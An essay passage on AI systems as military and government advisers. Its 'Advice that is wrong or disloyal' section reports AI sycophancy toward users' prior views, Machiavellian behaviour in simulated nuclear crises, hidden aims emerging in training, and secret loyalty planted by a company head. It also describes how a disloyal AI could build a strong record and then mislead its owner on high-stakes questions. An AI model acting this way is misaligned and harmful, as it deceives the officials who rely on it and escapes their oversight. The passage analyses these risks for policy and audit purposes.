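A government can lose a codebreaking advantage as soon as its enemy changes the cipher. An enemy that learns about an AI adviser cannot get rid of it as easily, so the owner could use it more boldly than the Admiralty used Ultra. But the enemy could build its own or steal a copy. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with excellent spies, because it had to produce plutonium. Thieves could copy an AI much faster, though they would still need enough computer chips to run it.

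In chess, a player with an extra rook and help from a program as good as Leela would beat Leela almost every time. In war, two equally good advisers would likewise largely cancel each other out, and numbers of ships, soldiers and factories would again matter more. Competition would also pressure commanders to accept advice, whether or not it was good. Hill and Blair warn that an officer who rejects plans he cannot understand may lose to an enemy who acts on them.

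Leaders might also fight over an advantage that does not exist. In another chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI. If they think the AI will soon let the rival destroy their nuclear forces, they may attack first, even if Fearon is right that no AI could make such a strike reliable.

### Advice that is wrong or disloyal

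AI models may adapt their answers to please the user, whereas a decrypted message is the same for everyone who receives it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investments and support for public policies. The model framed its advice too favourably toward what each person was already inclined to do. General Golikov similarly slanted the intelligence he gave Stalin toward what Stalin already believed. An AI that did this for every official could make closed-minded officials even harder to persuade.

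Different models may also have different biases. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Anthropic's Claude managed escalation much as a sophisticated human leader might, OpenAI's GPT was too optimistic, and Google's Gemini was Machiavellian. A government that chose its adviser for price or speed could acquire one of these tendencies without noticing.

Some advisers might have aims of their own. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that such aims can emerge during training without any enemy tampering, and that the problem may get worse as systems become more capable. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that the head of an AI company could deliberately make its systems secretly loyal to him and have each generation pass this loyalty on to the next. The systems could then help him fully while misleading his opponents with bad advice.

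A good record would not rule out disloyalty. The flood of real secrets from the Cambridge spies was good evidence that they were genuine, because Britain would have done itself too much harm by giving away so many to make fake spies believable. But an AI with hidden aims could give excellent advice on ordinary questions with little harm to those aims, then mislead its owner when something important was at stake. Suppose officials put the odds that their adviser is disloyal at 1 to 10. If a loyal adviser has a 99 percent chance of giving 1,000 good answers in a row and a disloyal one has a 95 percent chance, then 1,000 good answers lower the odds only to 0.96 to 10. Forethought therefore recommends that auditors examine an AI's internal workings and training data, a check that no government could make on a human adviser.
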